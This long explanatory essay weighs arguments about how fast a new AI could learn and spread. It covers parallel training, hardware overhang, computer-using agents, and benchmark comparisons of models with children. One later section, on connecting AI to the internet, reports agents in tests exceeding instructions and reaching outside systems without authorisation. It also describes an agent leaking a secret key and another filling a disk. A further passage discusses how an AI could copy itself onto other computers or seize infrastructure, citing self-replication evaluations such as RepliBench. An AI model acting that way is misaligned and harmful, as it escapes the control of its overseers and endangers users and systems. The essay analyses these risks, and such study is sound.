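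This is one person's guess about an experiment nobody can run, and the 12-year-olds have a handicap that an AI might not share. Part of the difference between 12 and 19 comes from the brain maturing, and the copies never age, so their brains don't mature. An AI's makers can enlarge its network or change how it learns. Still, the example suggests that running faster isn't enough if nobody knows how to use the extra time. Chiang's fast-running islands of digital children fail for much the same reason.

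### Letting many copies learn at once

OpenAI Five learned very slowly from each match, and OpenAI made up for this by running many matches at once. The system played for 45,000 years in total, equal to more than two thousand 20-year childhoods spent on one game, and by the end it could use only 17 of the game's 117 characters. OpenAI says it gained an average of 250 years of experience a day, which is consistent with that total over the 180 days when training was running. With each match running at half speed, that rate requires about 180,000 matches at once.

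The chess program AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, by playing quickly and running many games at once. According to Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, it spent 40 milliseconds on each move in training. In its later match against Stockfish, each player had a minute per move, 1,500 times as long. At that slower pace, one pair of players would have needed about 6,700 years of nonstop play to finish AlphaZero's 44 million training games. Even at the training speed, a game of about 80 moves takes more than three seconds, so one player could have finished only about 10,000 games in the nine hours of training. To reach 44 million, DeepMind had to run over 4,000 games at a time, using 5,000 specialised chips.

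Language models depend on the same mechanism in pretraining. A network processes many passages of its training text at the same time, adjusts its numbers, and moves on to the next set. Reading 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) one after another at ten tokens a second would take about 47,500 years.

Copies can also shorten the waiting that limits a single fast learner, as a hundred ovens would for the AI chef. If n copies could share the real-time part perfectly, the formula would become:

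T = E[(1 − r)/s + r/n]

Suppose an AI needs 20 years of experience (E) and runs 100 times faster (s), but a tenth of that experience involves waiting that can't be sped up (r). Learning then takes 2.2 years (T). If 100 copies (n) split the waiting and pool what they learn, T falls to 0.2 years. Pooling therefore deals with the waiting in principle, although someone has to pay for the equipment the copies wait on, such as ovens, and in practice copies never share the work perfectly.

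One obstacle is that some lessons depend on earlier ones, as with the soufflés. A million copies can't find out this year whether a new drug causes harm after five years. If half of the waiting in the example is sequential in this way, a hundred copies bring the total down only to 1.2 years, and unlimited copies would do hardly any better.

Developers can sometimes train a program on early signs of success instead of waiting for the final result. Training games of Dota 2 took up to two hours. If OpenAI had waited for each result before changing the network, it could have made only one update every two hours, but it made one about every two seconds. Berner and colleagues rewarded the program for smaller successes, such as gathering resources, and sent about 30 seconds of play at a time for analysis while the game continued. This works when people know what progress looks like partway through.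 Doctors similarly take a shrinking tumour as an early sign that a patient will live longer, though this sign is sometimes misleading.

Even in a game, experience has to reach the learning network quickly. In an early version of the system, each machine played a whole game before reporting, so the network learned from games played by a version of itself that was several hours old. The resulting changes were often useless or even made the network worse. In later tests, experience only a few minutes old was enough to slow training significantly. Reusing experience didn't help either. When the network trained on each piece two or three times, it learned about half as fast.

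Another obstacle is that copies resemble each other. Averaging many opinions cancels out errors only if the errors are different. Suppose all the copies are equally accurate, and c is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. In that case n copies are worth:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)c]

independent opinions. If c is just 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten, and a million are worth hardly more. A thousand human chefs also share fashions and bad habits, but they didn't all start with the same brain.

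The solution is to give the copies different experiences. OpenAI varied the characters and equipment from game to game, and in a fifth of the games the current network played against older versions of itself. Such variation is easy to create in a simulation. Copies working in different kitchens or offices would also face different problems, but merging what they learn into one system is a separate difficulty.

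Adding more copies eventually adds little to learning, even when every copy brings back something new. This is the best-measured limit on pooled learning. In each step of training, software takes a batch of examples, works out from each one how the network's numbers should change, and applies the average change. More copies mean larger batches. A single example gives a very noisy estimate of the right change, so averaging ten is much better than using one. But once the average is nearly exact, more examples barely improve it.

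McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a formula for this trade-off. Let B be the batch size and C the critical batch size, which is roughly where the noise and the signal are equally strong. Their result can take this form:

steps needed = fewest possible steps × (1 + C/B)

examples needed = fewest possible examples × (1 + B/C)

The steps have to happen one after another, so their number determines how long training takes, while the number of examples determines how much experience it uses. When B is far below C, doubling the batch almost halves the number of steps and uses hardly any more experience. When B equals C, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and examples. With ten times as many copies, it takes 1.1 times the minimum number of steps and 11 times the minimum number of examples, so learning is 1.8 times as fast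 but uses 5.5 times as much experience. Another tenfold increase would add only about 9% more speed.

How much copies help therefore depends on C, which varies widely. McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks and found that it predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. The values ranged from 20 examples, for a simple network that learned to reproduce pictures of house numbers, to over 10 million for Dota 2. C tends to be larger for harder tasks, and it typically grows at least tenfold during training. A great many copies could therefore speed up a general AI's training on hard subjects.

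But extra copies help least at the start of training. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured C in two language models and found that it was close to zero at first, rose quickly and then levelled off. An untrained network gets nearly the same crude correction from any example, so it gains little from seeing thousands at once. This early phase is short, and developers can adapt to it by starting with small batches and enlarging them as C grows. The researchers did this with the smaller model and got a slightly better result than the original training run in 43% fewer steps.

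Longer training also leaves room for more copies, but not enough to keep the training time constant. *Power Lines* (2025) finds that C grows as a power of the amount of training text, and quotes an earlier measurement, on a fairly small model, in which the power was 0.47. With that power, a hundred times as much text allows batches about 9 times as large, but the minimum number of steps still grows about 11 times. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the number of steps depends on the amount of text and hardly at all on the size of the network. So if a general AI needed far more experience than present systems, extra copies would handle part of the increase, but training would still take longer unless each step became faster.

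OpenAI's results were worse than the theory had suggested. The measured noise suggested that Dota 2 had room for far larger batches, so eight times as many games should have made learning close to eight times as fast. Early in training, it was only about 2.5 times as fast. Berner and colleagues suspect that the gain rises later, when the program faces stronger opponents, and they hadn't tuned the other settings separately for each batch size. In the earlier example, learning 2.5 times as fast would cut the two-year wait to about ten months, while perfect sharing among eight copies would cut it to three months.

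Games may also be a poor guide to other kinds of learning. OpenAI warned that getting so much experience can be impractical outside a game or a simulation. It mentioned one exception, a robot hand that learned entirely in simulation to turn a block over in its fingers and could then do it with a real block. Outside simulation, getting 250 years of experience a day would require about 90,000 robots working around the clock, or the same number of people for the AI to talk to.

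### How many copies could run on the training hardware?

Once training is over, the computers that did it are free to run copies. For present-day language models, a rough rule says how many. Let P be the number of weights in the network and D the number of tokens it reads in training. To produce one token, the computer uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, so it performs 2P operations. Training on a token takes about 6P, because working out how to adjust the weights costs roughly twice as much as the forward calculation. The whole of training therefore takes 6PD operations, and the same computers, running for the same length of time, could generate:

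6PD ÷ 2P = 3D tokens

Suppose a network is trained on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. Whatever the network's size, the same hardware could then generate 45 trillion tokens in another 90 days, or about 5.8 million a second. That is enough to run about 580,000 copies simultaneously at ten tokens a second each, which is about three times as fast as a person talks.

This calculation is an illustration, and real numbers would be lower. During training, the chips process long passages all at once and stay busy. But a model that is writing has to finish each token before starting the next, so the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. Every copy also needs memory for its own conversation or task, and the work per token rises as the conversation or task gets longer. If these losses wasted nine tenths of the capacity, about 58,000 copies would remain. The owner may also want most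 of the machines for customers or for training the next model. And a copy's writing speed may overstate how much useful thinking it does, since models often write pages of reasoning to reach a short answer.

The owner could run fewer copies faster, such as 58,000 at 100 tokens a second instead of 580,000 at ten, but only up to a point. Each token depends on the one before, so the owner couldn't use the whole data centre to run a single copy 580,000 times as fast.

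The figure is so high because current networks learn so inefficiently. A network that could learn as much from 150 million tokens would need a hundred-thousandth of the computing to train. Hardware just large enough to train it in 90 days could run about six copies. By this arithmetic, developers of a slow-learning network can run huge numbers of copies on the many machines they needed to train it.

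If developers found such an efficient method tomorrow, however, they could use it in the data centres they already own, which were built for less efficient methods, and start hundreds of thousands of copies as soon as training ended. Computing power that already exists when a new AI method arrives, and can be used for it at once, is called a hardware overhang. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg, two researchers on the future of AI, have argued that an overhang is one way a hard takeoff could happen. The size of the overhang depends on whether the hardware or the method comes first. There may be no spare hardware if developers find the method first and then spend years building computers powerful enough to run it, as the LessWrong user with the $10 million machine expected.

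Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses the number of AIs that people can run as one measure of takeoff. An AI that could do half of all mental tasks wouldn't replace half of all mental work if there were only enough computing power to run one copy. Davidson marks the point when AIs collectively far exceed humanity as the first year in which people could run ten billion human-level systems. In a worked example from the discussion of his report, training such a system takes 10<sup>32</sup> operations over four months, and its makers then use a tenth of that computing power to run copies. If each copy needs 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, they could run about 100 million.

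All such numbers depend on how much computing one mind needs. Davidson puts the human brain at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At the time, renting a chip that did 10<sup>14</sup> a second cost about $1 an hour, so he concludes that matching the brain would cost about $10 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders arrived at about $1 million an hour. They used nearly the same price per operation, and the difference comes from their estimate of the brain's computing, which is at least 100,000 times as high as his. The owner of a large data centre could run a great many artificial chemists if Davidson's estimate is right, but might struggle to run even one if theirs is.

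Copies of an AI that has finished learning don't need to be taught again, but each one needs a computer to run on. The *Takeoff speeds report* adds that the price of running them might not stay low. If AIs were doing trillions of dollars' worth of work, demand for chips could raise the price, and the supply of chips would then limit how many AIs anyone could run. The first AI able to do some valuable job might also start out very expensive and become cheaper later.

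## How hard is it to connect an AI to the internet?

Connecting an AI to the internet can mean training it on material from the web, letting it use websites and online services, or running copies of it on some of the billions of computers that the internet links. Each of these is possible without the other two. People who compare a new AI to a child tend to assume that connecting it would be slow and difficult, but the difficulty depends on which of these they mean.

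### Learning from the web

Learning from the web looked hard because a program would apparently have to understand text first. *The first AI probably won't be very smart* complained that Watson, IBM's quiz program, couldn't even parse English. Watson looked for ideas that appeared near each other, and it had so much text that this worked despite its terrible reading.

Pretraining got around the problem by making reading the task the network learns. Programs called crawlers download web pages, and developers filter the text before the network trains on it. The network uses a stored copy, so it isn't connected to the internet during training.

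One participant in an online debate about takeoff compared the first AI to a child with internet access, who can read all about mathematics and computer science and then the latest papers on AI. A language model is trained on much of that material before anyone uses it. If it looks something up later, the page is added to its input, but its weights normally stay the same.

### From a text browser to a whole computer

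Acting through the internet is harder, because websites are designed for people to read and click. A conventional program needs exact instructions for each site, and a small change to the page can make those instructions fail. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) traces tests of more flexible programs back to artificial web pages in 2018. Later tests used working copies of realistic websites, and then complete desktop computers.

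OpenAI's WebGPT, from December 2021, was an early system that browsed the real web. It was a version of the language model GPT-3 with a text-only browser. It could send a search query, follow links, scroll and copy out passages, then write an answer with references. In 56% of comparisons, human judges preferred its answers to those written by the people who had demonstrated the task. But it could only look things up, not fill in forms or send messages.

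In 2023, developers began giving models a wider range of tools. The developer gives the model a description of each tool, such as a calculator or a flight-booking service. To use one, the model writes a request in a set format. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's text, and the model continues from there. This works well, but somebody has to build a connection for each service.

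Computer-using agents avoid that work by operating the same screen, mouse and keyboard as a person. Anthropic released a model that could do this in October 2024, and OpenAI followed with its Computer-Using Agent in January 2025. The agent receives a picture of the screen, chooses an action such as clicking at a certain point, and then receives a new picture. One early difficulty was clicking in exactly the right place. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a smartphone agent that could identify the right button and still fail because it slightly misjudged the button's position.

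Connecting an AI to the internet now takes very little programming. Aggarwal and colleagues publish example code that gets a screenshot, prompts the model for an action, carries it out and repeats. The code is under 20 lines, not counting the function that calls the model and the software that runs the computer. Nearly all the difficulty is in the model's choice of action.

### How reliable are these agents?

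OSWorld, a 2024 test, measures whether an agent can complete tasks on a real desktop. Most tasks take a person a couple of minutes, and people complete about 72% of the full set. The best model scored 12% when the test came out, and OpenAI's agent scored 38% in January 2025. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, by 2026 four companies were reporting scores between 78.7% and 86.1% on a revised version.

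However, short jobs make agents look more capable than they are. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, introduced a much harder test in June, with 108 jobs that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim travel expenses by following a guide, finding the right amounts among messy receipts, matching them to bank records, and recovering an employee number from an old claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to stop and ask.

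The test scores the state of the computer at the end of each job, using an average of 27 checkpoints. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. To complete a job, a system must pass every checkpoint, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The best system in the June paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, completed only 20.6% of the jobs, although its partial score was 54.8%.

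Full completion is a demanding standard. An agent with an independent 97% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would complete only 44% of the jobs. But full completion is the right standard for many real jobs, since an expense claim with the wrong employee number is likely to be returned.

The agents usually failed because they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived partway through a job, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check their work. They rarely failed because they couldn't work the controls. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. They also did worse on longer jobs. Two of the leading models completed 20% to 24% of jobs that take a person under 45 minutes, but none of the models compared by job length completed a job of more than 163 minutes.

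Newer models do better, though it is hard to say by how much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Vellum, which sells AI development tools, quotes Anthropic's results on an August version of the test, in which Fable 5.1 had a partial score of 77.9% and fully completed 41.7% of the jobs, twice the rate in the June paper. But Steel, which keeps a leaderboard of such results, notes that Anthropic reported the figure itself and had modified the jobs and the grading, so part of the improvement may come from those changes.

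OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for its leading model, GPT-6 Astra. Aggarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University independently ran Astra on 52 of the jobs and measured 76.9%. Both are partial scores, so neither is comparable to the 20.6%.

Trying again doesn't help much. Aggarwal and colleagues ran Astra five times on 50 of the short OSWorld jobs. It fully completed 42 every time, never fully completed six, and had mixed results on two. Five copies of Astra working separately would have been hardly more useful than one, because they would have made similar errors.

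The agents are also only two to five times as fast as a person, far short of a thousand times, and they don't always finish the job. Astra took about 21 minutes per long job in the Carnegie Mellon test, and OpenAI reports roughly 40 minutes in its own simulation, compared with 1.6 hours for a person.

Part of the delay comes from software built for people. The usual test systems wait two seconds after every action to let the program on the screen respond. Aggarwal and colleagues built a version that returned a new picture of the screen within 28 milliseconds, but Astra then took 99 seconds per short job instead of 90. The picture often arrived before a menu or window had opened, so the agent had to look again. A model trained with the faster system might learn to wait just long enough, but it would still have to wait for the program. Cegłowski's point that the world runs at its own pace applies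 a little even to office software, though the delays are far shorter than a childhood.

### Does an AI need a body?

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists "AI doesn't have a Body and so can't Hurt Us" among the common objections to worrying about AI. Cegłowski's version, the example of Stephen Hawking and the cat, is more careful because it allows that an AI could act by persuading people to do things.

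An AI with internet access could do a great deal of modern work without persuading a person to act for it. The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* include banking, email, visa applications and insurance claims, which people also do entirely through a screen. An agent can also do harm unintentionally. In *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent asked to upload a software project could succeed but publish a secret access key along with it. Another agent found that the computer had about 398 megabytes of space left, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, and filled the disk.

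An AI with money could presumably hire people to do physical work, often without having to persuade them. Delivery drivers already take instructions from an app and seldom meet whoever wrote it. Brian Tomasik adds in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that an AI might gain control of devices connected to the internet, or convince people to give it access to sensitive control systems.

Lacking a body would limit how quickly an AI could change the physical world, but it wouldn't prevent the AI from affecting it. An AI could hire people to build a chip factory or grow a cell culture, but the work would go at their pace. It would also depend on their willingness to continue, and they might stop if they began to suspect what the work was for.

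All this assumes that people want the AI connected. Keeping it to the connections they chose is a separate problem. In 2026, AI agents being tested reached outside systems without authorisation. OpenAI later built an evaluation based on one of these incidents to see whether a model would exceed its instructions when a task was difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in the public product, the older GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its instructions in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI was testing its own models, and a model that passes this test could still exceed its instructions in a situation the test didn't include.

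### Running on other people's computers

In fiction, an AI often escapes into the internet and runs everywhere at once. This is much harder than using a website, and the sceptics have a stronger case here.

The first obstacle is size. A model with a trillion weights, each taking up one byte, would be a 1,000-gigabyte file, which takes about 22 hours to send over a good home connection of 100 megabits a second. A powerful graphics card for a home computer might have 24 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 42 of them just to hold the weights. A single data-centre server with eight of the largest specialised chips could hold the whole model, but it costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

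Those chips also read their memory much faster than an ordinary processor does. If the model uses all its weights for every token, an ordinary processor that reads 50 gigabytes a second would take 20 seconds per token, even if it had enough memory to hold the weights. Eight data-centre chips together could read the same weights in a few hundredths of a second. Many current models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which speeds up both kinds of machine, but the data-centre chips are still much faster.

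An AI might try to spread itself over many home computers instead. Each would hold some of the network's layers and pass its results to the next. If each step over the internet took 50 milliseconds, 42 computers would need at least 2.1 seconds per token, about 20 times as long as a model that writes ten tokens a second. The group could work on 42 separate texts at once, so its total output would fall less than its speed on any one text.

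It would also be fragile. If each computer were switched on and connected 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 42 would be available only 12% of the time. Spare computers would solve this, but they would raise the total above 42.

Training over such links is even harder. In the simplest method, the machines exchange a correction for every weight after every step. At two bytes per correction, each step requires sending 2,000 gigabytes, which takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second. Researchers have found ways to exchange corrections much less often, but a collection of home computers still can't match a data centre. An AI spread across the internet could therefore keep working, slowly, but would have great trouble training a better version of itself.

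The AI could avoid most of these limits by switching to a smaller model. A model with eight billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up four gigabytes and runs on a laptop. But it would be far less capable, and perhaps unable to carry out the larger model's plan. To keep all its ability, the AI would need data-centre chips, which it would have to rent, steal or persuade somebody to provide. The hardware that trained it could run a great many copies, but the owners can see what that hardware is doing and turn it off.

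The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured some of the skills an AI would need to do this by itself. Its *RepliBench* evaluation (2025) has 20 families of tasks, which cover getting money and computing power, obtaining a copy of the model's weights, starting the copy on a new computer, and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in nine families. The models had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running reliably. The researchers concluded that none of the five was a credible threat.

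The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put the success rate on its self-replication tests at about 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025. It also cautioned that the tests were simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. One reason for caution is that every stage of a real attempt has to work. If there were four stages, each with an independent 60% chance of success, an attempt would succeed 13% of the time. People would also try to stop a real attempt, and a failure might alert them before the next one. Still, the 2025 figures are probably too low for the agents of 2026, which are better at long computer tasks than the models tested.

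Tomasik suggests that a good way for an AI to spread would be to become a useful product that lots of people want to install, so it might not need to spread in secret. He thinks an AI no smarter than a person could perhaps seize the systems society depends on, even without runaway self-improvement, if it could copy itself from computer to computer.

People already distribute AI widely commercially. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run them. One such model, the Chinese Kimi K3, matched Astra's 89.6% on short jobs in the Carnegie Mellon tests, with both at particular settings, but took 4.4 times as long. On long jobs, the kind of work an AI would need to do to look after itself, Kimi K3's best partial score was 28.5%, against 76.9% for Astra.

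## How do today's AI systems compare with children?

Today's language models allow a direct test of two premises in the childhood argument: that a new AI can do less than a child, and that it learns slowly. A leading model can do many things on the day of its release that no child can, although small children have beaten recent models at some visual puzzles. But the model needed vastly more words to learn these things than a child ever hears.

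### Why no single age fits a language model

Adults wrote nearly all of the text that a network learns to predict in pretraining. Knowing some chemistry makes it easier to predict the next line of a chemistry textbook, so the network learns a lot of chemistry, along with law, programming and dozens of languages. It learns all of these over the same few months, whereas a child learns to recognise faces, then to talk, and starts learning chemistry perhaps ten years later.

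Text contains much less about skills people never have to put into words. Hardly anybody writes down how they follow one cable through a tangle of others. Developers also train models on pictures, but captions typically name the things in a picture without giving their exact shapes and positions. A model can therefore know as much science as a graduate and still make mistakes with pictures that a small child wouldn't make.

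*Kimi K3* (Kimi, 2026) reports that Kimi's newest model, K3, scored 93.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 58.5% on Kimi's own test of basic visual perception. Claude Fable 5 scored 92.6% and 57.2% on the same two tests. The paper gives no human score for the perception test, so the lower scores may only mean that the test is hard. To compare the models with children, researchers have to give both the same tasks.

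### The same puzzles for children and models

*KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) tested 42 children aged three to five, 250 adults and four AI models on visual analogies. In each puzzle, the player sees an everyday object change. It might turn upside down, double in size or be joined by a second one. The player says what kind of change it was, then exactly how the object changed, and then picks the picture that shows a different object changing in the same way. Guessing gives the right answer 25% of the time on the first question and 33% on the other two.

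The models did quite well on the first question, and three of them recognised colour changes and rotations better than the children did. They did worse on the second question and worst on the third, where the best model, OpenAI's GPT-o1, did worse than the children when the change involved a mirror image or the number of objects. The models had trouble even when the researchers told them the correct rule, but the children could describe a change and then apply it to something new.

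Each child solved only ten puzzles, two for each kind of change, so the children's score for mirror images comes from 84 answers. The models tested are also old by now. *A ViT-based Siamese Network for Visual Reasoning in the KiVA-ICCV Challenge* (jsalvasoler, 2025) reports 95.9% accuracy, which earned second place in a 2025 competition to build systems for the same puzzles. That network was built for visual analogies and can't do anything else. Its score shows that a neural network can learn the skill, but the children needed only a practice puzzle, with a kind of change that never came up in the test.

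*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 388 picture questions that need as little language as possible. In one, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the task is to say which bin each item goes into. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview switched to the wrong line where two lines crossed. Another type of question involves counting the blocks in a stack when some are hidden behind others. The adults tested got all of the block-counting questions right, while the best model got 20.5% right.

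Children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 answered 20 of the questions, with 20 children in each age group. Most of the leading models scored well below the average three-year-old. Only Gemini consistently scored above the three-year-olds, and it was still about 20 percentage points behind the six-year-olds. That gap is about four of the 20 questions, and all the children came from one school.

Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn a picture into a description and then reason about the description, which loses fine detail. Gemini's written reasoning for its wrong answers fits this. When asked to find the missing piece of a pattern, Gemini discussed which option had a "shoulder" and which had a "narrow neck", and picked the wrong one.

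By July, the scores on the full set of questions looked very different:

| Who answered | Published | Could run programs? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 adults | January 2026 | No | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | January 2026 | No | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | January 2026 | No | 34.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | January 2026 | No | 14.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | Yes | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Yes | 88.9% |
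| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Yes | 85.7% |

The July scores come from Kimi, which let the models write and run Python programs. A program can enlarge part of a picture or trace a line pixel by pixel, and the people had no such help. On another visual test in the same announcement, using Python raised Fable 5's score from 23% to 46%. Kimi gives no BabyVision scores without Python, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better vision. Some of it may also come from training on similar puzzles, since Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 more of the same types to see whether such training would help.

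A model that can run programs now does nearly as well as an adult on these puzzles. That result is the one that matters for most practical purposes, because developers can let any model run programs. It is still unclear whether the same model would see as well as a six-year-old without running programs.

A much larger study supports the idea that models have no single age. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six multiple-choice tasks covered vocabulary, understanding sentences, mathematics, working out what people in a story believe or feel, completing a pattern of pictures, and mental rotation (recognising a shape after it has turned).

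The models were good at the language tasks and mathematics. Two of the commercial models, GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every mathematics question right in one of the comparisons. But every model did about as well as random guessing on mental rotation, and even the commercial models were not very good at completing patterns. In mathematics, the children had trouble with multiplication and fractions, whereas the models had most trouble counting things in a picture.

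In some tasks, it makes sense to compare a model with a child of a certain ability. In mathematics and sentence understanding, the smallest models tended to choose the same wrong answers as less able children, who were often younger. The larger models resembled more able children. But there was no such general pattern for vocabulary or completing pictures, so a model that answers like a seven-year-old in one task may not do so in another.

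The test conditions may have held the models back. The researchers shrank the pictures to 512 by 512 pixels and limited the commercial models to 2,048 tokens per answer, while current models often write far more than that when reasoning about a hard question. The researchers also didn't test the strongest models of mid-2026.

### Games without instructions

These tests mostly measure what a system can already do. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet helped found, designed ARC-AGI-3 to measure how well a system learns something new. The test consists of small computer games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and then win. The score takes account of how many moves the player needs, so a system that wins only after thousands of random attempts gets little credit.

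When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, according to the foundation's later count. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Astra's 62.7% used the standard harness, the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models.

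The gap between Astra's two scores suggests that much of its remaining trouble was in keeping track of what it had already found out. The scores also show how quickly a claim that AI can't learn something may go out of date. In March, someone could have cited ARC-AGI-3 as proof that AI systems could hardly learn an unfamiliar game.

People can solve all the games, but the foundation's human baseline does not come from children. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether Astra learns a new game better or worse than a seven-year-old, who might also find some of the games hard. Neither starts from nothing, since a child has years of experience with play and Astra has its pretraining.

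### Fifty million words and fifteen trillion tokens

Models look much less impressive when we compare how much experience they and children need. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) cites research estimating that a child hears about 50 million words by the age of five, when the child handles grammar much like an adult. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a post on the website of Wellesley College's computer science department, calculates an upper limit of about 105 million words after four years, assuming a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. The post calls this a "ludicrously high estimate" and says the real number is probably at least ten times lower.

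For a model's reading, *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives a figure of about 15 trillion tokens, some from text and some from pictures. The developers started from an earlier model that had already done its own pretraining, so the full total is higher. A token is about three quarters of an English word. If all 15 trillion tokens were text, the ratio would be:

15 trillion × 0.75 ÷ 50 million = 225,000

By this count, the model processes 225,000 times as many words as a child hears in five years. Even if the child hears 105 million words, the upper limit, the ratio is about 107,000.

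But the model also learns far more than a five-year-old knows, so an educated adult might be a fairer comparison. Someone who hears and reads 10 million words a year will have taken in 250 million by the age of 25. The model has still read 45,000 times as many words. It knows more subjects and languages than any 25-year-old, but surely not 45,000 times as much.

These ratios don't measure data efficiency exactly, because models and children end up with different abilities. A model might have learned ordinary English grammar from a tiny fraction of its text and used the rest to learn other things, such as tax law and Icelandic. To test this, researchers have to limit the model to about as many words as a child gets.

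### Training on a child's share

In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category, from sources such as conversations with children, film subtitles and simple books. The organisers chose 100 million as a rough estimate of how many words a child has heard by the age of 13. That is about 8 million words a year, compared with 10 million a year if a child hears 50 million by the age of five.

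*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reports on the first round, which had more than 30 entries. The winning designs did better on the contest's tests than models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by training on easy text before harder text, but this mostly didn't help.

The result is less surprising than it sounds because the tests covered grammar and fairly simple understanding of language. A model trained on only 100 million words could do well on them without being able to explain a legal contract or write a working program. Entrants could also train their models on the same text repeatedly, whereas no child hears every sentence of its childhood hundreds of times.

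In the second round, in 2024, the best entry learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. None of the entries that learned from both text and pictures beat the organisers' own example models. Models trained with more compute generally did better. In 2025, the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the text and added a category for models that learn by interacting with another model. The fourth round, in 2026, added a category for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese.

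So a network can learn a good deal of grammar from as many words as a child hears, but it seems to have much more trouble with some constructions that every child masters. For example, in English you can turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question by moving the second "is" to the front. Someone who had only heard simpler sentences might move the first one instead and ask, "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Linguists have long argued over whether children hear enough examples to learn the right rule or must be born with some knowledge of grammar.

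According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, do hardly better than chance at forming such questions when trained on fewer than 100 million words. In one of the studies the paper reviews, going from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help. The kind of text made little difference either. Versions trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on a general grammar test as versions trained on as much text from Wikipedia, so GPT-2's trouble with questions doesn't seem to come from a lack of baby talk. But GPT-2 is an old design, and the BabyLM winners learn more from the same text, so a better learner might learn the rule.

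A child also hears words while looking at things. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on recordings from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They used 61 hours of video, about 1% of his waking hours, and 37,500 transcribed remarks people made around him. The network learned to match each remark to what the camera recorded at that moment.

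The researchers then tested whether the network could match a word such as "ball" to the right one of four pictures from the child's recordings. It chose correctly about 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million pictures with captions, got about 67%, although its training included no pictures of the child's home. When the pictures showed unfamiliar examples of objects on a white background, the child's network got only about 35% right.

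This experiment is good evidence that a simple learning method can connect some words to objects from very little experience. But the main test covered just 22 words, and the network couldn't talk. The child also chose where to crawl and what to look at, and the adults around him often talked about whatever had caught his attention, so the recordings were better teaching material than 61 hours of random video would have been.

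### Counting what children see

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a longtime critic of the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence, objects that counting words leaves out most of what a child learns from. In a widely shared post in 2024, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. At 10 bytes a second per fibre, the total is:

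16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 10<sup>15</sup> bytes

LeCun put the text used to train a large language model at 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of about two bytes each, or 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes. By this estimate, the child would have taken in about 50 times as much data as the model. He later used one byte a second per fibre instead of ten, which reduces the ratio to about six.

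Tan and colleagues similarly say, though without the arithmetic, that language models get much more language than people do and much less of every other kind of data. This fits the models' strength in vocabulary and weakness in mental rotation.

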